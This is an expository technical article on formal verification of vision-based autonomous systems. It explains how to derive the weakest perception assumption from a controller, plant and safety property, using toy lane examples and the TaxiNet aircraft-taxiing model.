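# Deriving the weakest perception assumption a controller needs, then checking it against data

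## The control loop and the two ways to specify perception errors

A perception assumption is a condition on the output of a machine's vision system under which engineers can prove that the whole machine stays safe. The idea comes from formal verification, the part of computer science that uses mathematical models of systems to prove their properties. Self-driving cars, drones and taxiing aircraft increasingly get their position from neural networks, which turn a camera image into a few numbers, such as "1.2 metres left of the centre line". Engineers have equations for how the vehicle moves and can read the controller's code, but they have no comparable description of how a scene becomes those numbers. So they put a condition on the numbers, prove safety under that condition, and treat whether the network meets it as a separate question.

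### One notation for the loop

A sensor, a perception network, a controller and the plant (the physical system under control) form a loop, each passing data to the next. Adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance already have roughly this structure, as Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*. The right-hand column below follows a lane-keeping car that Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, studied in simulation.

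| Symbol | Meaning | In the lane-keeping car |
|---|---|---|
| x | plant state | position and heading |
| m(x) | true percept, or ground truth | actual distance from the lane centre and angle to the lane |
| e | surroundings | light, road surface, lane markings |
| s(x, e) | image | camera frame |
| z = h(s(x, e)) | estimate | the network's values for distance and angle |
| u = g(z) | command | steering angle |
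| w | disturbance | wind, a slipping tyre |
| f(x, u, w) | next state | position and heading a moment later |

One iteration of the loop takes the plant from state x to f(x, g(h(s(x, e))), w). The ground truth m(x) does not appear in this formula because the controller never receives it.

In the car, the network LaneNet marks lane pixels in an image of 512 by 256 pixels, and further code fits curves to them and reads off a distance d and an angle ψ. The controller steers by ψ + arctan(K·d/v), where K is a fixed gain and v the forward speed, up to the limit of the steering. Anyone with this formula can calculate what a wrong d does to the steering angle. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a wet road changes d. (Hsieh and colleagues' own model has no disturbance w.)

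### Safety, invariants and conformance

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For the car, the bad states are those more than 2 metres from the middle of the lane. A car can be in its lane and still be unable to avoid leaving it, for example when it is ten centimetres from the edge, moving fast and pointing outwards. Proofs therefore use an invariant, which is a set R of safe states such that a system in R at one step is also in R at the next. A car that starts in R then stays in R at every later step.

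Designers usually find R by pretending that perception is perfect, so that f(x, g(m(x)), w) stays in R whenever x is in R. The perception assumption says how far real estimates may depart from that ideal. Write A(x) for the set of estimates that an assumption A permits when the plant is in state x. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, who call such a map a perception contract, place two conditions on it. With a disturbance added, they read:

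- Correctness: for every x in R, every z in A(x) and every w, the next state f(x, g(z), w) is in R.
- Conformance: for every x in R and every e within the intended operating conditions, the real estimate h(s(x, e)) is in A(x).

The task is to find a set A(x) that is large enough to contain the network's estimates and small enough to prove the plant safe. Any network conforms if A(x) contains every possible estimate, but the safety proof then fails, while allowing only the ground truth makes safety easy to prove but rules out every real network. Conformance is also a matter of degree in practice, because engineers measure it on a finite collection of images.

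For example, suppose a cart must stay within 1 metre of the middle of a track. The network produces an estimate z of the cart's offset x, in metres. At each step the controller moves the cart back by half the estimate, and a disturbance w pushes it by up to 0.1 metres in either direction, so the next state is x − z/2 + w. With perfect estimates the offset halves at each step, give or take 0.1, so the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant. The set A(x) of estimates that keep the cart in this interval runs from 2x − 1.8 to 2x + 1.8. In the middle of the track, any estimate between −1.8 and 1.8 keeps the cart within its limits. At the right-hand edge, where x = 1, the estimate may lie anywhere from 0.2 to 3.8, so the network may overstate the offset by 2.8 metres but understate it by only 0.8. A single accuracy figure doesn't show that the tolerable error depends on the cart's position and the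 direction of the mistake.

### Why engineers do not simply verify the network

Some tools can prove properties of neural networks. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, reported proofs for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, that the network's advice was either constant or never a particular wrong answer in 177 regions of the input space. Those networks take five numbers as input and have 300 hidden nodes. By contrast, a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and perception networks can have millions or billions of parameters.

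Faster tools would ease the problem of size, but nobody can write down the statement to prove. "For every image of a car one metre left of centre, the output is close to one metre" needs a formal description of which images show such a car. Hsieh and colleagues remark that a lane is hard to specify in terms of pixel intensities, whereas "stay in the lane" is easy to specify in terms of position. Network verifiers work on relations between pixels and outputs, but a perception assumption relates outputs to the true state behind the pixels, so Mitra and colleagues conclude that network verifiers cannot check it.

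Changes in the surroundings add to the difficulty, since the same state yields different images on different days. In Miao and colleagues' driving simulations, rain and fog enlarged the errors, and in one scene the detector missed a vehicle. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that a low sun could endanger vision-based flight control.

Some researchers have tried to model the camera and the scene anyway. One method in Mitra and colleagues' survey models the scene as triangles and the camera as a pinhole, then splits the possible vehicle positions into regions from which the camera takes identical pictures. The analysis took about an hour for the largest scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges. A real street has far more, and a proof about one synthetic scene does not apply to other streets. Other researchers train a generative network to produce plausible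 images for each state, but it is then uncertain whether the generated images resemble real ones.

### The assume-guarantee rule

What remains is to divide the proof. Let M₁ be the controller together with the plant, M₂ the sensor together with the network, and P the safety property. Verification researchers write ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains M₁ and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest assume-guarantee rule has two premises:

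1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: controller and plant are safe under assumption A.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: perception satisfies A, with no further conditions.

It follows that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. For an invariant R, the argument is by induction. The plant starts in R. Whenever its state x is in R, the estimate lies in A(x) by conformance, so the next state is also in R by correctness. The plant therefore never leaves R, and perception has to conform only on states in R.

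The first premise concerns g and f, which are code and equations, so a model checker or an optimisation program can settle it conclusively for the equations. Whether f describes real tyres on a real road is a further assumption, though control engineers have long experience with it. The second premise concerns whether the network satisfies A on images from a real camera. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, call a formal check of this premise infeasible, and Miao and colleagues likewise treat conformance as something to validate on data. Satisfying A on ten thousand images is good evidence about similar images but not a proof, and the conclusion about the whole system can be no firmer than that evidence.

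Splitting the argument at least forces someone to write down the second premise, which researchers often neglect to do. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of systems that combine software with physical machinery. Assumptions about sensing and perception made up 8.5 per cent of the labels they assigned, compared with 53.8 per cent for assumptions about models. They judged the perception assumptions underspecified even where a safety claim depended on them.

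### Two orders of work

The rule does not specify where A comes from. The bottom-up approach starts with the network's measured errors. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write the estimate as ground truth plus error, z = m(x) + v, so that v contains everything unknown about the camera and network. They record errors on sample runs and use conformal prediction to fit an error envelope, a set that contains all or most of them. In its basic form, conformal prediction sorts the recorded errors. With 99 errors and a target of 90 per cent, the bound is the 90th smallest, and a new error from the same source stays within it with a probability of at least 90 per cent. Errors along a single run depend on one another, so whole runs need a more careful version. They then try to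 prove safety by computing every state the plant could reach with errors of that size and checking whether any is unsafe. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, describe this order as typical and warn that it can give drastically conservative results. Suppose the cart's worst recorded error is 1 metre. A uniform bound of 1 metre exceeds the 0.8 metres allowed at the edge of the track, so the proof fails, even if every error of that size occurred in the middle, where it does no harm. Both papers address this by letting the bound vary with the state.

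Top-down work begins with the plant. Păsăreanu and colleagues first check the controller with perfect perception, which exposes mistakes unrelated to the network. Then they let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and remove the sequences of estimates that drive the plant into an unsafe state. The remaining sequences form the assumption. They aim for the weakest assumption, meaning one that permits every perception behaviour compatible with safety. None of these steps requires images or a network. Engineers use data afterwards to check whether a particular network stays inside the permitted set, and how often it strays. The interval from 2x − 1.8 to 2x + 1.8 for the cart is a top-down result because it follows from the controller, the disturbance and the width of the track.

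Some methods combine the two approaches. Hsieh and colleagues fit the centre of each permitted set to the network's outputs by linear regression, which captures the network's systematic bias. They then compute from the plant and the safety requirement how far the set may extend around that centre.

### From software components to cameras

In a 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu traces assume-guarantee reasoning to work by Jones in 1983 and Pnueli in 1985. For a long time, its users had to come up with the assumptions themselves. They would check a component against an environment that could do anything, look at the resulting failure, decide that no real environment would behave that way, and write an assumption to exclude it. They often had to repeat this several times.

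In 2002, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer automated that step in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*. Their algorithm reports that a component is safe in every environment, reports that it is unsafe in every environment, or constructs an assumption satisfied by exactly those environments in which it is safe. In one of their examples, a program shares a variable with its environment and protects its own access with a lock. An ordinary check reports a violation because an unrestricted environment could ignore the lock. Their algorithm returns the missing condition, that the environment must take the lock too. They compared the assumption to the environment's "winning strategies" in a game against a system that tries to reach an error. They applied the method to control software for an experimental Mars rover at NASA.

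There the environment was mostly other software, which a model checker could also examine. But Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh soon noted in *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions* that an autonomous system's environment may be unknown, in which case nobody can prove the assumption about it. They suggested monitoring the environment during operation. Engineers face the same problem when perception relies on a camera and a neural network.

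In a 2018 white paper, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu extended the scheme to deep learning. Their example is an emergency braking system that must stop the car within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and vehicle is that the car stops in time if the network outputs red. For the network, they proposed grouping training images into clusters and proving that every input near a cluster's centre receives the same label. Such a contract covers only the regions around the clusters, and those may not be the regions on which braking depends. Păsăreanu and her colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the white paper had left open how to connect these contracts to the safety of the system. Their new method instead derives a condition on the network's outputs from the controller, the plant and the safety property, without analysing the network or using any data.

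## What makes an assumption the weakest, and when only one exists

Many assumptions are enough to prove safety. For the cart on its track, we can assume that the estimate is exact, or that it is off by at most 0.8 metres. We can also assume that it lies between 2x − 1.8 and 2x + 1.8, which permits everything the other two do. Păsăreanu and colleagues call an assumption weakest if the perception modules that satisfy it are exactly those with which the controller and plant satisfy the safety property.

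Any useful assumption guarantees that the loop is safe if the perception module satisfies it. The weakest assumption also provides a rarer guarantee, that the loop is unsafe if the module violates it, so a violation is never just a sign that the assumption was too strict. The 0.8-metre rule is not the weakest assumption because it also rejects harmless errors in the middle of the track.

In this definition, "unsafe" means that some sequence of disturbances allowed by the model leads to a bad state, whether or not that sequence ever occurs in practice. For example, the model allows the strongest gust to coincide with the worst estimate. If strong winds never blow in fog, a network that errs only in fog could violate the assumption and never cause an accident.

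### Perception as a player

Researchers compute the weakest assumption by modeling the problem as a safety game. At each step, a player who knows the true state x picks the estimate z, an opponent picks the disturbance w, and the plant moves to f(x, g(z), w). The player loses if the plant ever reaches a bad state. In control engineering, the controller usually chooses the commands, and everything else, including faulty sensors, counts as its opponent. Here the controller's code is already written, so the only choice left to the player is the estimate.

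A strategy lists, for each state, the estimates that the player may choose. It is winning if no opponent can defeat the player, whichever of the listed estimates the player picks. The weakest assumption is the most permissive winning strategy. Engineers use this strategy only as a list to check the network's outputs against, so it doesn't matter that a real network has no access to the true state and isn't playing a game.

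Least restrictive strategies have a long history in supervisory control, a branch of control theory for systems driven by discrete events, such as production lines. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham asked when a supervisor can keep such a system within a set of legal event sequences. They reduced the question to finding the largest controllable subset of those sequences. A subset is controllable if the supervisor can confine the system to it without having to block an event it has no power over.

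In the perception problem, an assumption can rule out estimates, but it must accept whatever state the plant is actually in. Păsăreanu and colleagues adapted their older algorithm for software components to add this restriction. Without it, "the car never drifts to the edge" would count as an assumption about the camera.

### The fixed point

The computation first finds the states from which the player can win, and then the estimates that keep the plant among them.

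1. Let W be the set of all safe states.
2. Remove a state x from W if, for every z, some w takes f(x, g(z), w) out of W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.
4. For each x left in W, set M(x) = {z : f(x, g(z), w) is in W for every w}.

Step 2 must be repeated because each removed state becomes another state to avoid. If the only safe move from a state led to one that has just been removed, that state must be removed too.

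M is the weakest assumption because a perception module is safe exactly when it conforms to M on the states that the loop visits. If a module keeps the loop safe against every disturbance w, its estimates lead from each state the loop can visit only to states the loop can also visit. Step 2 therefore never removes any of these states from W, and every estimate the module produces in a visited state x belongs to M(x). Conversely, if a module conforms to M on the states that the loop visits, the loop is safe by the usual induction, with W as the invariant.

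This argument holds whether or not the module uses earlier camera frames. M also needs no memory, because the network's past errors don't change which estimates are acceptable now, provided the plant is still in W.

*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) studies how much freedom a winning strategy can leave in games on graphs. For safety games, it gives essentially the procedure above and shows that "stay in W" is the biggest winning strategy, since no winning strategy can let the play leave W. In *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, Wonham and Ramadge had earlier described their largest controllable subset in a similar way, as the largest fixed point of a monotone operator. A fixed point is a set that another round of the procedure leaves unchanged. "Monotone" means that a larger starting set never produces a smaller result, which guarantees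 that a largest fixed point exists.

With finitely many states, the repetition must end, at the latest when no states remain. It also takes little computation, in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) expresses the same strategy as a list of forbidden moves, which are all the moves that would take the player out of W, and finds them in time proportional to the number of moves in the graph. With continuous states, the repetition may never end, so engineers often choose an invariant by other means.

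### A lane with five positions

Suppose a car's position x across a lane can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, with positive numbers to the right, and any other position is off the road. The network's estimate of x, called z, can be any integer. The controller uses only the sign of z. It steers the car one position left if z is positive, one position right if z is negative, and not at all if z is 0. The car also drifts by w, which is −1, 0 or 1, so its next position is x − sign(z) + w.

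At position 2 the drift may push the car to the right, so the controller has to steer left, which it does only if z is at least 1. At position 1 it only has to avoid steering right. At position 0 even a wrong turn and a drift in the same direction leave the car at 2 or −2, which is still on the road. Every position has at least one estimate that works, so step 2 removes nothing and W contains all five positions.

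| True position x | Permitted estimates M(x) | Permitted errors z − x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | z ≥ 1 | −1 or more |
| 1 | z ≥ 0 | −1 or more |
| 0 | any integer | any |
| −1 | z ≤ 0 | 1 or less |
| −2 | z ≤ −1 | 1 or less |

Engineers often prefer a single error bound that holds everywhere. The largest set of errors acceptable at all five positions is {−1, 0, 1}, the overlap of the entries in the last column. This uniform bound excludes many estimates that M permits. If estimates can range from −10 to 10, there are 105 pairs of a true position and an estimate, of which M permits 63 and the uniform bound permits 15. A network that estimates 9 when the car is at 2 violates the uniform bound, although the controller responds as it would to a correct estimate.

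A small change to the road shows the removal step at work. Let a soft verge at position 2 pull any car there one further position to the right. Even if the controller steers left, a drift to the right now takes the car from 2 to 3, so step 2 removes position 2. It removes nothing else, but the remaining positions have a new neighbour to avoid. At position 1 the network must now report at least 1, where 0 used to be enough, and at position 0 it may no longer report a negative number. The road at positions 0 and 1 has not changed at all. (The two positions on the left keep their old sets.)

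### Largest as a set of runs, not as a map

M is the only weakest assumption in one sense but not in another. If there is no verge or drift, so that the next position is x − sign(z), and the car starts at 0, the procedure requires z ≥ 0 at position 2 and z ≤ 0 at position −2, and allows any estimate at the positions in between. A different rule, which requires an estimate of 0 at position 0 and allows any estimate elsewhere, is also safe because the car never leaves position 0.

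The union of the two rules is not safe. It permits every estimate at every position, so a network could output −1 three times in a row, which would move the car from 0 to 3. If the union of two safe maps is unsafe, no safe map can contain both.

In this small example one can count the alternatives. For each stretch of road that includes position 0, from {0} alone to the full width, there is a map that keeps the car on that stretch and permits anything beyond it. There are nine such stretches and so nine maps, and none contains another. Every safe map fits inside at least one of them. (With drift the same thing happens, but the counting takes longer.)

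Comparing assumptions by the runs they permit from the starting state, rather than position by position, removes the difficulty. The stay-at-0 rule permits only the run in which the car sits at 0 and the network reports 0 forever, and M permits that run too. The rule's generous entries for other positions have no effect because the car never reaches them. Bernet and colleagues compare strategies by the plays they allow, and their uniqueness result is stated for that comparison. An engineer who wants a map can do the equivalent by fixing the invariant first. For a given invariant R, the largest correct map permits exactly the estimates that keep the plant in R. A smaller R gives a map that is stricter at some states and leaves others unconstrained.

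A controller's memory can cause the same problem. In *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations*, Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues (2021) asked how far an environment may depart from its model before a given controller fails. They represented a departure as a set of transitions added to the model. In one example, the controller always takes action b, except after the plant has passed through states 1, 2, 1 and 4 in order, when it takes action a and violates the safety requirement. Adding only a transition from 1 to 2 is safe, as is adding only one from 1 to 4, but adding both makes this sequence possible.

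They restored uniqueness by requiring the controller to choose sound actions after every history, including histories that should never occur. They proved that a single largest perturbation exists for such controllers when the requirement has the form "stay within this set of states".

Their case study also shows that the weakest assumption depends on the controller. A drone must avoid a second drone that patrols a building, and the model has 2,000 conceivable transitions. A controller that keeps the drone in one place tolerates 1,936 of them, one that lets it venture out tolerates 1,928, and one that forbids every action tolerates all 2,000. A weak assumption may therefore reflect a controller that permits little action, just as a parked car is compatible with any perception module.

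### Several safe envelopes

In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) allowed for several maximal answers and computed all of them. They call a set of extra transitions robust if the controlled system stays safe with those transitions added. Their safety envelope is the collection of all robust sets that are not contained in a larger robust set. There is only one such collection, though it may contain several sets. If the environment is not restricted further, a deviation is safe if and only if it fits inside at least one of these sets.

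In the running example, the safety property allows a certain action to happen at most twice. Several extra transitions are harmless individually, but some combinations let the action happen a third time, so there are three maximal safe sets of transitions. The algorithm begins with a single fixed point W over combined states that also record how often the action has occurred. But the environment's own states don't include this count, so forbidding a transition in the environment forbids it at every count, and there is more than one way to choose which transitions to forbid.

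This choice makes the computation slower. The running time can grow exponentially with the number of combined states, because the basic algorithm works through the subsets of W. A shortcut that skips redundant subsets let the program finish every case study in under five seconds. Without the shortcut, it exceeded the five-minute limit on all but the running example.

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw led to fatal overdoses. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks. Ordinary verification finds the models of both machines safe as long as the nurse follows the normal workflow. Each machine has four maximal deviations, but the envelope of the Therac-25 is strictly smaller. It excludes the sequence in which a nurse selects the electron beam, moves the cursor back up and switches to X-rays, because the machine could then fire before a protective component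 had rotated into place. After Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the terminal software to block the keyboard until the component was in position, the two envelopes were equal.

### Simple shapes, open designs and other properties

Restricting the form of an assumption can also mean that no single weakest one exists. In the lane-keeping car's steering formula, an error in the angle can add to an error in the distance or cancel it. In a simplified version, the two errors, in suitable units, must add up to something between −1 and 1, so the permitted errors form a diagonal strip. An engineer who wants separate limits for each error needs a box inside that strip. She can allow errors of up to 0.5 in each, or up to 0.9 in the angle and 0.1 in the distance, and neither box contains the other. Using balls instead of boxes doesn't restore uniqueness, because equally large balls fit anywhere along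 the strip. Hsieh and colleagues resolve this in their method by taking the centre of each set from data.

Uniqueness fails for a more basic reason when the controller has not been chosen. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a method by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann for specifications that no controller can meet in every environment. The method looks for an assumption, as weak as possible, under which some controller can succeed. Minimal safety assumptions of this kind are efficient to compute but not unique. In the five-position lane, for example, a network that swaps left and right works with a controller that swaps them back. One could therefore assume either M or its mirror image and build a suitable controller for that assumption. No single controller works for both, because a report of 1 could then come from either edge of the road.

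*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) uses an operation called a quotient to compute what a missing component of a mobile robot must guarantee, given the contracts of the other components. With the controller given, perception had to deliver data no more than 0.40 seconds old and locate a person to within 0.30 metres. The same calculation can derive the requirement on the controller when perception is given. Out of 288 candidate controllers, 12 met the requirement derived for perception data up to 0.80 seconds old, and 24 met the one derived for data up to 0.20 seconds old.

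For properties other than safety, a weakest assumption may not exist. Suppose the car, without drift, must also return to the centre at some point. From position 1, the network can report 0 any finite number of times before it reports a positive number, so there is no longest acceptable delay. A step-by-step rule that permits every finite delay also permits an endless one, because there is no particular step at which the delay becomes too long. Bernet and colleagues proved more generally that any game with a biggest winning strategy is essentially a safety game. Computing minimal assumptions of the "something must eventually happen" kind is also NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method is fast in every case.

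### What the assumption may mention

Păsăreanu and colleagues define an assumption as weakest only relative to the quantities it can refer to. If it can refer to fewer of them, it must be at least as strict.

The contracts in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) include only the quantities that perception estimates, such as the distance from the lane centre. Other variables, such as speed, stay hidden. The paper defines a maximal set Γ of pairs, each made up of a true value and an estimate. A pair belongs to Γ only if the estimate preserves the invariant in every configuration with that true value, whatever the values of the hidden variables.

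In the five-position lane, suppose a fast car moves two positions with each steering correction and a slow car moves one. At the edges and at ±1, the permitted estimates are the same for both. At position 0, the slow car is safe with any estimate, but the fast car is safe only with an estimate of 0, because a needless correction of two positions plus a drift of one would take it off the road. An assumption based only on position and estimate must therefore require an estimate of 0 at the centre. A slow car whose network outputs 1 there violates the assumption while still safe, so the "only if" half of the definition fails for that car.

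Astorga and colleagues regard this strictness as an advantage. In one of their simulated scenes, the car drives in the rightmost lane of a three-lane road, but the network detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one. The resulting steering preserves the invariant at low speed but not at higher speed. Checking the invariant during a slow drive would therefore pass this image, while the contract rejects it. The contract's strictness seems right for judging the network, but an assumption that includes the speed would cause fewer needless stops when deciding whether this particular car should brake now.

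Γ may also be impossible to write in a logic that software can handle, because its definition covers an unlimited number of configurations and involves the sines and arctangents of the vehicle's motion. Astorga and colleagues therefore look for smaller sets inside Γ, built from if-then tests on sums and differences of the true and estimated values. These sets still guarantee safety, but a network that leaves one of them may also be safe.

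The strictest case is an assumption that mentions only the estimates, which may be all that is available during normal operation. Suppose the car in the five-position lane starts at 0 and is subject to drift. If the network reports 0, the car may then be anywhere from −1 to 1. The next report must be at least 0 in case the car is at 1, and at most 0 in case it is at −1, so it has to be 0 again. Now the car may be anywhere from −2 to 2, and no report is right for both edges. A positive or negative first report leads to the same problem after two steps. Without drift, adding up the steering moves gives the car's position, so a usable assumption exists.

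### Empty assumptions and the check with perfect perception

An assumption that permits no continued operation is empty. In the last example it was empty for lack of information, but the plant alone can also be the cause. If the drift in the lane ranges from −2 to 2 while the controller still corrects by one position at a time, the first round of the fixed-point procedure removes positions 2 and −2, because from there the car may leave the road even with the best correction. The second round removes the other three, because from each of them the drift can carry the car to a position removed in the first round. W is now empty, so no camera or additional training data can make this car safe. The car needs stronger steering, or the designers have to show that such drifts do not occur.

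W can also be non-empty but exclude the plant's starting state, in which case the plant is unsafe from that state with any perception module. The algorithm of Giannakopoulou and colleagues then reports the component as unsafe in every environment. Even when the lane itself poses no such problem, designers can create one by choosing too strict an invariant. Astorga and colleagues mention a rule that the car must move closer to the centre line at every step. Very near the line, even a tiny error in the network's estimate puts the estimated position on the wrong side and breaks the rule, although the car is well inside its lane.

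A non-empty assumption does not prove that the design is sound. Suppose a programmer gets a sign wrong, so that the controller steers towards the edge that the network reports. The next position is then x + sign(z) + w. The procedure still keeps all five positions, and it permits only negative estimates at position 2 and only estimates of 0 or less at position 1, with the signs reversed on the left side. This is the correct weakest assumption for the broken controller, but at positions 2 and −2 only a network that mistakes one side of the road for the other can satisfy it.

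The check with perfect perception catches this error before anyone collects images. With z = x, the faulty car at position 1 steers right and may end up at 3. This is why Păsăreanu and colleagues begin with the check, while Astorga and colleagues and Miao and colleagues assume safety under perfect perception. The check is whether M(x) contains the ground truth at every state the plant can reach when all estimates are exact. If it does not, the engineers have to repair the controller before M can serve as a requirement for the network.

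## Computing the assumption by model checking: the TaxiNet aircraft

When the controller and the plant have finitely many states, a model checker, which is a program that explores every state a model can reach, can compute the weakest assumption automatically. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of airport taxiways. The system gets the aircraft's position from TaxiNet, a neural network that processes images from an onboard camera.

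### The aircraft and its limits

TaxiNet computes two numbers from each colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft and the line in degrees. Negative numbers mean left.

Developers trained and tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Taxiway markings have standard shapes and colours, but skid marks, poor light and bad weather can hide them. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) report mean absolute errors of 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees on 11,108 images from their industrial partner.

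The partner also set two safety limits. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it, because a larger angle would be hard to correct. TaxiNet's outputs cannot show that the aircraft has broken a limit, because the developers scaled them to always lie within the safe range.

### Nine classes and three commands

To get a finite model, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide distance and heading into three classes each.

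| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the line | class 0: −8 to −2.7 m | class 1: −2.7 to 2.7 m | class 2: 2.7 to 8 m |
| Heading | class 1: −35° to −11.67° | class 0: −11.67° to 11.66° | class 2: 11.66° to 35° |

They write each combination as a pair with the distance first. So [1][0] means near the line and pointing along it, and [2][2] means to the right of the line and pointing further right. (The numbering is irregular: the middle class is 1 for distance but 0 for heading.)

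The controller has three commands, and each of them answers three of the nine possible estimates:

- Turn left: [1][2], [2][0] and [2][2].
- Go straight: [0][2], [1][0] and [2][1].
- Turn right: [0][0], [0][1] and [1][1].

For example, the controller goes straight at [0][2] because an aircraft that is left of the line and points right is already on its way back. (The printed controller code has "go straight" for [0][0] instead of [1][0], but the published automaton shows that this is a misprint.)

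If the aircraft points straight ahead and goes straight, nothing changes. If it points straight ahead and turns left or right, it moves one distance class to that side and ends up pointing that way. If it points to one side and goes straight, it moves one class to that side and keeps its heading. Turning the opposite way straightens it without moving it sideways, while turning further the same way breaks the 35-degree limit. Moving outward from an outer class breaks the 8-metre limit. The model contains no wind or other disturbance, and the aircraft starts at [1][0].

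Păsăreanu and colleagues model the controller and the aircraft as labelled transition systems, which are finite graphs whose edges carry named actions, such as "the estimate is [1][0]" or "the true class is now [2][2]". When two such systems run in parallel, they perform their shared actions together and all other actions separately. The controller and the aircraft share the steering commands. The estimates come from outside the two systems and, in the model, can take any value at any time.

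Before computing the assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues checked the model with perfect perception, and their tool, the Labelled Transition System Analyser, found no errors. The check covered only one of the nine classes, because an aircraft at [1][0] with a correct estimate goes straight and stays at [1][0].

### Six steps from model to assumption

The algorithm adapts the 2002 procedure for software components.

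1. Compose the model with the complement of the safety property, an automaton that enters an error state as soon as a run breaks the property. (For TaxiNet, the errors are already part of the aircraft model.)
2. Hide every action that the assumption may not mention. Here that leaves the true classes and the estimates, and hides the steering commands.
3. Propagate errors backwards: if a hidden action or an update of the true class leads from a state to the error state, treat that state as an error too.
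4. Determinise the result, so that each sequence of visible actions leads to only one state.
5. Add a "sink" state, and send every missing transition to it.
6. Remove the error state and all transitions into it. What remains is the assumption.

The backward propagation in step 3 finds the last moment at which perception could still have prevented the failure. Once the controller has read a bad estimate, perception can't change the bad command that follows or the aircraft's response to it, so the estimate is at fault.

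The 2002 algorithm propagated errors over hidden actions only. Its components were programs, which can block a shared action, for example by never requesting a lock, whereas a camera cannot stop the aircraft from moving. Suppose a failure appears in the model as a visible update, "the true class is now off the taxiway". The older algorithm's assumption would allow the estimate that caused the failure and forbid the update. If the error is also propagated over the update, the assumption forbids the estimate instead.

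The additional step makes no difference for TaxiNet, because the aircraft in this model fails through a hidden action. An earlier draft by Păsăreanu and colleagues describes the algorithm without the step and contains the same automaton. The step matters for models in which the failure is visible.

Determinisation matters when the same visible actions can lead to different states. For example, if a gust sometimes pushes the aircraft sideways, the same sequence of true classes and estimates could leave it on the taxiway or off it. The algorithm tracks the set of all states the model could be in, and treats the whole set as an error if any state in it is an error. Giannakopoulou and colleagues justify this rule on the grounds that the environment can't guarantee safety with a sequence that sometimes ends in failure. The network's estimates must therefore keep the aircraft safe whether or not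 the gust occurs.

The sink state covers events that never happen in the model. For example, an aircraft that goes straight from [1][0] always stays in [1][0], so the sequence "go-straight estimate, then true class [2][0]" never occurs. But a network could still process a camera image taken at [2][0]. If the assumption had no transition for this sequence, every real network would violate it just by being able to respond. The sink accepts the sequence and everything after it. In the nine-class model, 182 transitions lead to the sink from the other states.

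The sink can make an assumption weaker than its designers expect. In the Mars rover software, Giannakopoulou and colleagues expected the algorithm to require the environment to take a lock before using a shared variable. The assumption it produced was more permissive, because an environment that holds the lock can only read back values it wrote itself, and any other reading led to the sink.

### Reading the automaton

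When both true classes and estimates are visible, the assumption for TaxiNet has 14 states besides the sink. The next event is an estimate in seven of them and an update of the true class in the other seven. Each true class leads to only one state, so the automaton fits in a small table. The columns group the estimates by the command they trigger, and each entry gives the next true class.

| True class | Estimate [1][2], [2][0] or [2][2]: turn left | Estimate [0][2], [1][0] or [2][1]: go straight | Estimate [0][0], [0][1] or [1][1]: turn right |
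|---|---|---|---|
| [1][0] | [0][1] | [1][0] | [2][2] |
| [2][2] | [2][0] | error | error |
| [2][0] | [1][1] | [2][0] | error |
| [1][1] | error | [0][1] | [1][0] |
| [0][1] | error | error | [0][0] |
| [0][0] | error | [0][0] | [1][2] |
| [1][2] | [1][0] | [2][2] | error |

Suppose the aircraft starts at [1][0] and TaxiNet wrongly reports [0][0]. The controller turns right, and the aircraft moves to [2][2]. The network has not violated the assumption, because any estimate was safe at [1][0]. At [2][2], the only safe estimates are [1][2], [2][0] and [2][2], all of which make the controller turn left. Going straight would take the aircraft off the taxiway, and turning right would break the heading limit.

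At [2][2], then, the assumption allows TaxiNet to report that the aircraft is near the line, as long as it also reports that the aircraft points right. It also allows TaxiNet to report that the aircraft points straight ahead, as long as it places the aircraft on the right side of the taxiway. Making both mistakes together gives [1][0] and takes the aircraft off the taxiway, even though each number is wrong by only one class. Păsăreanu and colleagues turn entries like this one into local specifications, which are rules for testing single images.

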